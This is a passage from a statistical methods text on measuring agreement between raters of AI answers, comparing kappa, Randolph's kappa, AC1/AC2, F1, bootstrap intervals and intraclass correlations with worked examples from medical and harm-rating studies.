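In the skewed table, the two raters agreed that 92 of the 100 answers were harmless and 2 were harmful. Each rater used "harmless" 95 times and "harmful" 5 times. Agreement on "harmless" is therefore (2 × 92) / (95 + 95) = 0.97, and agreement on "harmful" is (2 × 2) / (5 + 5) = 0.40. If one rater calls an answer harmful, the chance that the other does too is 40%.

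Low agreement on harmful answers barely lowers exact agreement, which Vanbelle and colleagues show is an average of the two category figures, weighted by how often the raters use each category. Here exact agreement is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94, and agreement on harmful answers contributes only 0.02 of that.

Kappa is 0.37 for this table, which is low enough to raise concern but doesn't show which category is unreliable. Another pair of raters might both call 34 answers harmless and 34 harmful, and disagree on the other 32, with each rater calling half of those harmful. Their kappa is almost the same, at 0.36, but their agreement is 0.68 on both categories. A developer with the first pair can send the eight answers that either rater called harmful to a third expert. With the second pair, neither label is dependable, and the definition of harm probably needs revising. A safety evaluator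 therefore learns more from the two category figures than from any single coefficient. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also recommends reporting both figures for two-category ratings.

The same formula works with more categories. In the earlier table of three-category clarity ratings, agreement was 0.77 on "clear", 0.95 on "unclear" and only 0.21 on "partly clear". These figures show that the problem is in the middle category, and calculating them doesn't require merging categories.

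The category figures aren't corrected for chance, so they need to be read alongside the category shares. Raters who guessed, but used the labels at the same rates as in the skewed table, would average 0.95 on "harmless" and 0.05 on "harmful". The observed 0.97 on "harmless" is therefore barely better than guessing, while the 0.40 on "harmful" is much better. Correcting either figure for chance in the usual way gives 0.37, the same as kappa, so a chance-corrected coefficient can't show which category is weaker.

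A figure for a rare category is also very uncertain. The 0.40 depends on eight answers, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. The figure also doesn't show whether one rater is stricter. It would still be 0.40 if Rater A had called eight answers harmful and Rater B only two of those. A report should therefore print the counts beside the figure.

Some studies instead use the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of answers both raters put in the category divided by the number that at least one rater put there. For "harmful" this is 2 out of 8, or 0.25. The two measures always rank pairs of raters in the same order, but Jaccard is lower unless agreement is perfect or zero, so readers need to know which one a study used. Vanbelle and colleagues repeat a rule that a Jaccard value of 0.5 or less is no better than a coin toss. This is much too harsh for rare categories,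 because if Rater B had tossed a coin for each of the 100 answers, B would have marked about 50 as harmful and Jaccard would have been about 0.05.

### Comparing lists

Sometimes raters list what they find, such as the errors in an answer, instead of choosing a category. Exact agreement doesn't work here, because nobody can count the errors that neither rater listed. The usual measure is F1, which is twice the number of items that appear on both lists, divided by the sum of the two lists' lengths. Category-specific agreement uses the same formula.

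In the 20 judgments that both tax experts read, the first expert listed 47 legal issues. The second listed 37, all of which the first had also listed. F1 is (2 × 37) / (47 + 37), or 88.1%. F1 is the same whichever list is the reference, so it doesn't show that all ten unmatched issues came from the first expert, who evidently had a lower threshold for what counts as an issue. Reporting the share of each expert's issues that the other also listed, here 78.7% for the first expert and 100% for the second, shows this difference.

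The experts agreed even more closely on which laws and cases mattered to each issue, with an F1 of 97.1%. But they listed citations only for the 28 issues they had both accepted, using the AI model's wording of each issue. The figure therefore excludes any disagreement over citations that disagreement about the issues would have caused.

Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017) show in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* that Cohen's kappa rises toward F1 as the number of things that neither rater reported grows. In their example, two radiologists independently listed the lesions in full-body scans of 84 children. They found 173 lesions in common, and each found some that the other missed, 76 in all. F1 was 0.820. Kappa would be 0.789 if each scan had 17 places where a lesion could appear, and 0.815 if it had 95.

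F1 needs little correction for chance when there are very many possible findings, because two raters are unlikely to pick the same one by luck. This argument doesn't apply to short answers. If two raters each highlight one sentence at random in an eight-sentence answer, they will match one time in eight.

F1 also depends on what counts as the same item. When Carpentier and colleagues asked only whether each radiologist had found any lesion in a child, kappa rose to 0.919. Similarly, two experts may agree that an answer contains an error but point to different sentences. In the scan study, a third radiologist matched the lesions. A project comparing lists of errors would ideally have someone who wrote neither list do the matching, and it should fix the matching rule before anyone sees the results.

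### Comparing written comments

Raters' explanations or suggested corrections rarely match word for word, so a researcher has to measure how different they are. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) describe a general method in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*. The researcher chooses a distance function, which gives 0 for identical texts and larger numbers for less similar ones. They then compare the distances between texts that different raters wrote about the same item with the distances between texts about different items. If the same-item distances are clearly smaller, the raters agree more than chance would explain.

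Braylan and colleagues illustrate this with translations, using a distance based on shared sequences of words. Translations of the same sentence varied a lot, but few were as far apart as translations of different sentences. The average distance alone would not have shown this, because it has no natural scale.

The quality of the result depends on the distance function. One that counts shared words would put "safe with blood thinners" very close to "not safe with blood thinners", and "risk of bleeding" far from "dangerous with anticoagulants". Braylan and colleagues warn that a poor choice adds noise and makes agreement look lower than it is. They also find that Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the averages of these distances, is hard to interpret because the acceptable value varies with the task and the distance function.

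They propose two alternatives that compare the full sets of distances instead of their averages. One builds on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This measure helps in choosing between distance functions. The other, sigma, gives a lower bound on the share of same-item distances that are significantly smaller than expected by chance. Sigma is easier to explain to a reader who doesn't know the distance function.

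Comparing two comments on the same AI answer with comments on answers to other questions is a weak test of whether the raters agree. Two comments on the ibuprofen answer will probably both mention ibuprofen and blood thinners, so they will look more like each other than like a comment about ringworm, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Comparing them with comments on other answers to the same question is a harder test. Even then, it is safer to ask raters for a label as well as a comment, and to use the comments to find out why the labels differ.

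### Calculating an interval by resampling whole questions

Many of these measures have no simple formula for a confidence interval. The bootstrap avoids the need for one by treating the data as a stand-in for the population and sampling from it repeatedly:

1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many questions as the original. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
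2. For every question drawn, include all of its answers and both raters' ratings of them.
3. Recalculate the measure on the new sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Piccioli and colleagues did this with court judgments instead of questions, keeping each judgment's issues and citations together. The interval for F1 was 79.2% to 97.8% for issues and 94.1% to 100% for citations.

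Resampling single ratings or answers usually makes the interval too narrow, because answers to the same question are not independent. If two raters disagree about whether people on blood thinners can take ibuprofen, they will probably disagree about every answer that says so. Suppose a study has five answers to each of 20 questions, and the raters agree on 80 of the 100. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of about 72% to 88%. If agreement on one answer has a correlation of 0.3 with agreement on another answer to the same question, the interval should be about 68% to 92%. If the raters always agreed on all five answers to a question or on none, the study would have only 20 independent observations, and the interval would be about 62% to 98%.

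In the scan study, allowing for several lesions in the same child makes the interval around 0.820 nearly twice as wide. The formula that Carpentier and colleagues give for independent findings produces an interval of about 0.78 to 0.86, while their bootstrap, which allows for these repeated lesions, gives 0.74 to 0.89.

Resampling questions shows how much the result might change with other questions, but not with other raters. Two or three experts are too few to resample usefully, so the interval applies only to those experts. The bootstrap also fails when the sample contains no disagreement. Every issue on the second tax expert's list was also on the first's, so every new sample gives 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty.

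Rare categories cause a similar problem. If the 100 answers in the skewed table came from 100 different questions, about 13% of the new samples would contain neither of the two answers that both raters called harmful. Agreement on "harmful" would be zero in those samples, so the interval would start at zero. Drawing more of these samples wouldn't narrow the interval, because the study has too few harmful answers.

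## Using agreement coefficients designed for skewed ratings

Separate figures for each category show where raters disagree, but reviewers often want one number that corrects for chance. Several coefficients provide one without dropping sharply, as kappa does, when nearly every answer gets the same rating. They keep kappa's formula and change only the chance term, using a different assumption about how raters guess. In the skewed table, where two raters agree on 94 of 100 answers, kappa is 0.37, Randolph's kappa is 0.88 and AC1 is 0.93.

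### Randolph's kappa, S and PABAK

Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who ignored the answers would choose every category equally often. With q categories, two such raters both choose a particular category with probability 1/q × 1/q. They could match on any of the q categories, so chance agreement is 1/q:

Randolph's kappa = (exact agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

For the skewed table, this gives (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. With three or more raters, the formula uses exact agreement averaged over pairs of raters.

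The formula has several names. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published it for two raters in 1954 as S, and some software lists it as the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. With two raters and two categories, it equals PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, which is calculated differently. The researcher replaces both agreement cells of the table with their average, does the same for the disagreement cells, and calculates Cohen's kappa for the new table. In the skewed table, the agreement cells of 92 and 2 both become 47, and the disagreement cells stay at 3. The result is the balanced table, whose kappa is 0.88. PABAK is therefore the kappa the raters would have had if they had agreed on as many harmful answers as harmless ones.

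The fixed chance term in Randolph's kappa is probably too low when nearly every answer is harmless. Raters soon notice the skew, and someone who stops reading will probably keep choosing "harmless" instead of using both labels equally. Two such raters would match far more than half the time. The usual argument for a fixed term is that nobody tells raters how many answers to put in each category, so the calculation shouldn't treat their category shares as given. Randolph's kappa also adds no information beyond exact agreement, because for a given number of categories each can be calculated from the other.

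### AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the kappa paradoxes. Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* distinguishes easy items from hard ones. Raters classify the easy, "textbook" items by their content and may rate the hard ones at random. Only random ratings can produce agreement by chance, so the chance term should depend on how many items are hard.

Nobody knows which items those are. AC1 estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the categories. If π is the average share of ratings in a category, the researcher calculates π × (1 − π) for each category and adds up the results:

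- Estimated share of hard answers = sum of π(1 − π) / (1 − 1/q)
- Chance agreement = 1/q × estimated share of hard answers = sum of π(1 − π) / (q − 1)

In the skewed table, the sum is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. This implies that 19% of the answers were hard and that raters would agree by chance on half of those, or 9.5% of all answers. AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. In Gwet's interpretation, removing the 9.5 answers per 100 on which the raters would agree by chance leaves 90.5, and they agree on 84.5 of those.

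The estimate of how many answers are hard is the weakest part of the method. In the balanced table, where each rater calls half the answers harmful, the method estimates that all the answers are hard. The table gives no evidence for this, since half the answers might have been obviously harmful and the rest obviously harmless.

With two categories, AC1's chance term is 1 minus the chance term in Fleiss' kappa. In the skewed table, the chance term is 0.095 for AC1 and 0.905 for Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa subtracts the agreement expected from random raters with these category shares, while AC1 subtracts their expected disagreement. If ratings become more skewed but exact agreement stays the same, AC1 therefore rises and Fleiss' kappa falls.

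With q rating categories, the chance-agreement term is at least 1/q in Fleiss' kappa, exactly 1/q in Randolph's kappa, and at most 1/q in AC1. A larger chance term lowers the coefficient, so for the same ratings, AC1 is always at least as high as Randolph's kappa, which is at least as high as Fleiss' kappa. A researcher who computes all three and reports the highest will therefore always report AC1 or a coefficient tied with it.

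### AC2 and partial credit

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near agreement. The researcher chooses a weight for every pair of categories, with 1 for a match and less for a wider gap. The chance term in Rehman, Lu and colleagues' *ragR* (2026) works for any weights:

Chance agreement = (sum of all weights) × (sum of π(1 − π)) / (q × (q − 1))

With quadratic weights on a three-point scale, a match counts as 1, a one-step difference as 0.75 and a two-step difference as 0. Suppose two raters label 100 answers for harmlessness.

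| | Rater B: harmless | Rater B: mildly harmful | Rater B: seriously harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmless | 84 | 4 | 1 | 89 |
| Rater A: mildly harmful | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Rater A: seriously harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 8 | 3 | 100 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The raters match on 88 answers and differ by one step on 10, so observed agreement is 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.955.
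2. The nine weights are three 1s, four 0.75s and two 0s, which add up to 6.
3. The sum of π(1 − π) is 0.89 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.2006. Chance agreement is 6 × 0.2006 / (3 × 2) = 0.2006.
4. AC2 is (0.955 − 0.2006) / (1 − 0.2006) = 0.94.

Quadratically weighted kappa for the same table is 0.50. The high AC2 should not reassure a safety evaluator. Of the five answers that at least one rater called seriously harmful, the raters agreed on only one, and two of the other four got "harmless" from the other rater.

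The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of coefficient. With linear weights, a one-step difference gets half credit and AC2 falls to 0.92. With no partial credit, AC2 becomes AC1, which is 0.87 here. In one of Gwet's worked examples, exact agreement is 62% and five coefficients, including kappa, alpha and AC1, lie between 0.46 and 0.51. Partial credit raises them to between 0.73 and 0.83. Gwet therefore recommends fixing the weights before rating starts. An AC2 value is hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the weights.

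### The number of categories

Randolph's kappa rises with the number of categories even if the raters agree no more often.

| Categories | Chance agreement | Randolph's kappa at 80% exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.77 |

This is reasonable if raters use all the categories, because matching is harder with five categories than with two. But the formula also counts categories that nobody uses. If two raters agree on 80% of answers using only "harmless" and "harmful", adding an unused "mildly harmful" to the form raises Randolph's kappa from 0.60 to 0.70. If they use both labels equally often, the unused category also raises AC1 from 0.60 to 0.73. Cohen's kappa doesn't change. Values of Randolph's kappa are therefore not comparable between scales with different numbers of categories, which was one of the difficulties in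 CQA-Eval.

Software can cause the opposite problem by dropping unused categories. Gwet's commercial program AgreeStat and free R package irrCAC both calculate all of these coefficients. By default, irrCAC reads the categories from the data, so users must supply the full list if any went unused. The two tax experts who rated summary form on a five-point scale used only 4 and 5. With quadratic weights, their AC2 is 0.98 when all five categories are included, but it drops to 0.74 when only the two used categories are, because 4 and 5 then become opposite ends of the scale.

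### High scores for raters who don't judge

Suppose two raters never read the answers, and each labels a fixed share of them harmless at random. Their labels are unrelated, so a coefficient that corrects for chance might be expected to be about 0. Randolph's kappa and AC1 are about 0 when each rater uses the two labels equally often, but they can be far from 0 when the raters favour one label.

| Share each rater calls harmless | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
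|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If two raters choose at random and each puts 95% of the answers in the same category, they agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. With AC1's chance correction of 0.095, the coefficient is (0.905 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.90, almost as high as the 0.93 for the skewed table. AC1 can also be far below 0 for unrelated ratings. If one random rater calls 90% of the answers clear and the other 10%, they agree on 18%, and both AC1 and Randolph's kappa are −0.64.

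AC1 can rise when raters agree less about the rare category. If the raters in the skewed table had agreed on 94 harmless answers and no harmful ones, kappa would fall to −0.03, but Randolph's kappa would stay at 0.88 and AC1 would rise from 0.93 to 0.94.

This also happens with real ratings. Rehman and colleagues had two people and an AI judge decide whether a set of documents supported each of 175 statements taken from AI answers. Nearly all the statements had support.

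| Comparison | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| Between the AI judge and the people | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

Measured by AC1, the AI judge agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other. But the judge seldom picked out the same unsupported statements as the people, who often picked out the same ones as each other. Rehman and colleagues report this difference but still describe the judge's agreement as very strong, which is the wrong conclusion for anyone who wants the judge to catch unsupported claims.

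Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) report a similar result in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. Pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders in 67 patients. For each of three disorders, one pair agreed that 9 of their 10 patients did not have it and disagreed about the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The researchers, who include Gwet, prefer AC1 because it is close to the pair's 90% agreement. But the pair never agreed that a patient had any of these disorders, so their ratings can't show whether they would recognize a case.

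AC1 does have the practical advantage of always being defined. When both raters put everything in one category, AC1 is 1 but kappa is undefined. The same paper nevertheless lists a kappa of 1 for ten comparisons in which neither clinician diagnosed anyone. An AC1 of 1 is no better evidence of reliability in those comparisons, because two people who had never met the patients could also have answered "no" every time.

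Partial credit makes the problem worse. The tax experts' ratings of summary form had a near-perfect AC2 of 0.98, but if they had given out the same numbers of 4s and 5s at random, AC2 would have averaged slightly higher.

### The case for AC1

Gwet's chapter contains a good reply, which is that kappa's chance term is valid only if all the ratings are independent, as though neither rater had looked at the items. Real raters look at the same items, so their ratings should be related, except on the few items where they are in doubt. If so, two raters who guess on every answer are a poor test of AC1, because hardly any study has such raters. Kappa's error is worse in ordinary use, since it counts agreement on obviously harmless answers as luck.

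The two imaginary raters who are each 95% accurate illustrate the point, because they agree on 90.5% of answers however rare harm is.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

For judging how good these raters are, Randolph's kappa and AC1 are steadier than kappa when the distribution of ratings changes. Quarfoot and Levine (2016) judge coefficients by this kind of steadiness in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* In one of their examples, three people estimate seven pilots' years of experience. Twenty of the 21 ratings are 1 and the other is 2, so the raters disagree about only one pilot, but Fleiss' kappa is negative.

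In their second example, eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 nine-point scales. On the scale for how likely a problem was to give students a positive view of mathematics, Fleiss' kappa and two similar coefficients, including Krippendorff's alpha, were between 0.17 and 0.20, while the Brennan–Prediger coefficient was 0.61 and AC2 was 0.71. On difficulty, where the ratings were well spread, all five coefficients were close to one another. Quarfoot and Levine had chosen the problems to cover a wide range of difficulty and had not considered the other scales. With only 12 problems, the standard errors were often around 0.2, but a gap between coefficients calculated from the same ratings doesn't depend on which problems were sampled.

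It is reasonable to want a steady coefficient, but it should also distinguish accurate raters from random ones. When 5% of answers are harmful, the two accurate raters agree on 90.5% of them, and so do two random raters who each call 95% of answers harmless. Randolph's kappa is 0.81 for both pairs, and AC1 is slightly higher for the random pair (0.90) than for the accurate pair (0.89). Kappa does separate them, at 0.45 for the accurate pair and 0 for the random pair. Gwet's reply assumes that raters judged most of the answers rather than guessing, but a reliability study is partly meant to find out whether they did.

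### An experiment with known answers

The right chance term depends on how people guess, which Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tried to measure in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest. The longest bar was between 1 and 8 pixels longer than the next, and any other bars were much shorter. The researchers knew the right answer every time.

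They paired the judgments and resampled the 9,950 pairs to build 384 rating sessions, each with 100 items and two raters. The sessions varied in difficulty, in the number of categories (2, 4, 6 or 8) and in skew, from an even split to 99:1.

Zhao and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could estimate how often raters agreed by luck. In practice, people guessed only between the two longest bars, so two guessers were as likely to agree on the right bar as on the wrong one. The researchers therefore doubled the agreement on wrong answers to get the total chance agreement, subtracted this from exact agreement, and called the remainder true reliability. They then compared seven measures with true reliability, and five of those measures appear below.

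| Measure | Squared correlation with true reliability | Average error | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| S (Randolph's kappa for two raters) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

True reliability averaged 0.56. Exact agreement best predicted which sessions were more reliable, but it was 13 points too high on average. AC1 came closest to true reliability.

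Kappa was inaccurate mainly because of skew. As the split went from 50–50 to 99–1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. S and AC1 were instead sensitive to the number of categories. Between two and eight categories, average S rose from 0.40 to 0.64 and average AC1 from 0.47 to 0.66, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. The extra categories were mostly empty, since few people chose the short bars.

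The experiment supports Gwet's theory that people guess mostly on hard items, but AC1 estimated the resulting chance agreement poorly. True chance agreement rose from 2% in the easiest sessions to 38% in the hardest, while AC1's estimate rose only from 15% to 19% and kappa's fell from 63% to 51%. Both estimates are based on category shares, which don't show how difficult the items are. Aickin's alpha, an older coefficient that also separates easy from hard items, estimates the share of easy ones by repeated calculation, but it works only for two raters.

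Exact agreement also had a built-in advantage. True reliability was defined as exact agreement minus chance agreement, so exact agreement was too high by only 13 percentage points on average. The chance-corrected coefficients measure something slightly different, because they also divide by 1 minus chance agreement. With the averages from this experiment, even a coefficient with exactly the right chance term would give (0.685 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.64, not 0.56. The definition also ignores whether raters can pick out a rare category, so any fall in kappa with skew counted as an error.

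The rankings are weak evidence about ratings of clarity. Anyone can check the length of a bar, but two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer is clear without either being wrong. They may also agree because both mistake short sentences for clear ones, and that agreement is neither luck nor a correct judgment. Without right answers, there is no way to count the wrong agreements and double them.

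Raters of AI answers probably guess differently too. Zhao and colleagues note that raters often expect a skew in other tasks, though their own raters weren't told about it and couldn't have worked it out. A rater on their two-hundredth harmless answer certainly expects "harmless", and will guess it when tired. Kappa assumes that guesses follow the category shares, so its chance term may be more realistic for AI answers than it was for bars. The finding that people guess more on harder items still applies, and that amount of guessing follows neither the skew nor the number of categories.

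### What published studies report

Google researchers used Randolph's kappa to check ratings of Med-PaLM 2, a medical AI model. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), three physicians independently answered 12 questions about each of 140 long answers, such as whether it contained a sign of incorrect comprehension. The researchers chose Randolph's kappa over Krippendorff's alpha because some faults were rare. Randolph's kappa was above 0.8 for ten questions and above 0.6 for the other two, which were about missing content and unnecessary information.

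Those values are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Physicians saw no sign of incorrect comprehension in 98.6% of ratings. If they had flagged the other 1.4% at random, Randolph's kappa would still have been 0.94, assuming a yes/no scale. The same calculation gives more than 0.8 for 7 of the 12 questions, and 0.58 for missing content. For most of the questions, a kappa above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that the physicians agreed better than random raters would, though they may have agreed far better. It is better evidence for the question about medical consensus, where random flagging would give only 0.70.

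Some of the same researchers later reported both Randolph's kappa and alpha. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians, health equity experts and consumers look for bias in medical answers. Agreement was generally modest on Randolph's kappa and generally poor on alpha. Which group was most consistent also depended on the coefficient. Physicians' agreement was at least as high as the other groups' on Randolph's kappa, and the equity experts' was at least as high on alpha.

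Differences in skew could produce this pattern. On the 240 questions used to measure agreement on single answers, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. Assigning yes/no labels at random at those rates would give a Randolph's kappa of 0.71 for the physicians and 0.31 for the experts. Physicians could therefore look more consistent just because they reported bias less often. Pfohl and colleagues attribute the gap between the coefficients to the kappa paradox, and add that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor ratings when raters bring different experience to a complex task.

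A study from February 2026 goes further by reporting three measures side by side. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), annotators rated responses from eight AI models on a five-point scale, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". They also flagged responses in the lowest category that were simply refusals. The agreement figures for five of the models were:

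| Responses from | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Pixtral 12B | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses had the highest AC2 of all eight models and the second-lowest alpha. A reader who saw only AC2 would think annotators agreed best on these responses. Ford and colleagues explain that most disagreements on the last three models were between neighbouring categories. That helps explain the high AC2 but not the low alpha, since alpha can also give credit for near agreement. Alpha is low because there was little variation for the annotators to agree about.

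The exact agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is too low for a five-point scale. Annotators chose "not at all harmful" in 89.3% of ratings. Two annotators can disagree only if at least one of them chooses something else, which can happen in at most about 21% of pairs, so exact agreement should be at least about 79%. The most likely explanation is that the calculation treated refusals as a sixth category, as the study's charts of disagreement do. If so, GPT-4o's high alpha may partly reflect how easy refusals are to recognize, because they made up 63% of its ratings and less than 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Readers need to know which categories were included in the calculation, as well as which coefficient was used.

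### When each coefficient is defensible

Randolph's kappa is defensible for comparing sets of answers that raters judged on the same scale, especially if some sets contain more harmful answers than others, since it doesn't fall just because harm is rare. But exact agreement ranks the sets in the same order and is easier to explain, so the main reason to calculate Randolph's kappa is to compare a result with earlier studies that used it. Randolph's kappa isn't suitable for deciding whether a three-point scale works better than a two-point one.

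AC1 is reasonable when most answers are easy and there is separate evidence that the raters read them. That evidence could come from a balanced set in which the same raters recognized harmful answers, or from planted answers with known faults. AC1 then describes how consistently the raters handle ordinary material. AC2 does the same for ordered scales if the researcher chose the weights in advance and a near miss is a minor error. Neither coefficient can show that raters recognize a rare fault. The usual verbal bands for kappa don't suit AC1 or AC2, because raters who choose their ratings at random can score 0.90.

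Kappa and alpha are still better when the labels must separate harmful answers from harmless ones, as in training data for a safety filter. If only a handful of answers are harmful, the raw counts are more useful than any coefficient.

Whichever coefficient a researcher chooses, it helps to also report the value that random raters with the same category shares would get. For the skewed table, AC1 is 0.93, compared with 0.90 for random raters, and Randolph's kappa is 0.88, compared with 0.81. Readers can then see how little of the high figure depends on the raters judging the answers.

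## Estimating the reliability of averaged scores and of each rater

The coefficients so far compare one rater's ratings with another's. But many evaluations use only averages, such as the mean clarity score that three raters give an answer or a system's mean score over 200 answers. Averaging cancels out some of the raters' errors, so an average can be reliable even when single ratings aren't. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out that many language studies average several ratings but report only the reliability of single ones, which makes their data look less reliable than it is. They recommend reporting both.

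### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats each score as the sum of four parts: the overall mean, how far the answer is above or below it, the rater's bias, and noise.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean |
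|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

An analysis of variance gives a mean square of 2.85 between answers, 2.50 between raters and 0.25 for what is left over. The leftover figure is the noise variance. Subtracting it from the other two figures, then dividing by the number of raters or answers, gives the remaining variances:

- Answers: (2.85 − 0.25) / 2 = 1.30
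- Raters: (2.50 − 0.25) / 5 = 0.45
- Noise: 0.25

The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness between raters as error, which gives 1.30 / (1.30 + 0.45 + 0.25) = 0.65. The consistency form excludes these differences, which gives 1.30 / (1.30 + 0.25) = 0.84. The two values differ because Rater B scores a full point lower on average. Five answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 500.

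Whether to report consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the developer will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest averages, but that a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. Consistency is enough for ranking only if the same raters score every answer. If Rater A scores half the answers and a stricter Rater B scores the other half, Rater B's answers will rank lower because of that strictness, so absolute agreement matters for ranking too. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms whenever raters differ in strictness.

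Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when the answers barely differ. If the same two raters scored answers whose clarity had a variance of only 0.10, absolute agreement would drop to 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.13 and consistency to 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29. A study should report the three variances with the coefficient, because they show whether a low value comes from poor rating or from similar answers.

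### Averaging several raters

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rater. If R is the reliability of a single rating and k is the number of raters:

Reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

For R = 0.40 and three raters, the formula gives 1.20 / 1.80 = 0.67. It works because averaging preserves the differences between answers but divides the error variance by the number of raters. With one rater, 40% of the variance comes from the answers and 60% from error. Averaging three raters cuts the error variance from 0.60 to 0.20, so the reliability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67.

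| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The gains shrink quickly. Starting from 0.40, the first two extra raters add 0.27, while going from five raters to ten adds only 0.10.

A published reliability figure can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on whether it describes a single rater or the average of several. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers rated medical guidelines. The intraclass correlation was 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of all four, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The higher figure is the right one if the study uses averaged scores, but it is a poor guide to the reliability of a later project with only one reviewer.

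A developer can also use the formula to plan a study. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI models' creativity in drawing, aims for a reliability of at least 0.75, which requires 3 × (1 − R) / R raters, rounded up. In an earlier set of human ratings of drawings, R was 0.39, so five raters would have been enough. *PainterBench* estimates R for its own raters from a pilot of 30 drawings. Estimates from such small pilots are imprecise. With the chosen number of raters, the predicted reliability for creativity was 0.85, with a lower bound of 0.76.

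The formula assumes that additional raters are as reliable as the first ones, that they judge the same quality on equally varied answers, and that their errors are unrelated. The last assumption is the most likely to fail. If every rater's scores are one point too high, the average is too. The intraclass correlation won't reveal this, because adding the same constant to every rater's scores leaves it unchanged, as Liljequist and colleagues show.

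Raters can also share a bias that affects some answers more than others, such as mistaking length for clarity. Suppose real clarity accounts for 25% of the variance in single ratings, a shared preference for length for 15%, and individual error for 60%. The intraclass correlation counts both clarity and the shared preference as agreement, so it is 0.40, and averaging ten raters' scores raises it to 0.87. But clarity accounts for only 54% of the variance in that average (0.25 / 0.46), and adding more raters can't raise that share above 62.5%.

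Averaging is also questionable when raters disagree on principle, as Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists did. If their intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30 are for single ratings, the average of all three would have a reliability of 0.23 to 0.56, and reaching 0.80 on the least reliable dimension would take 41 psychiatrists. That average would be stable but might not match any one psychiatrist's judgment.

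### Buying more raters or more questions

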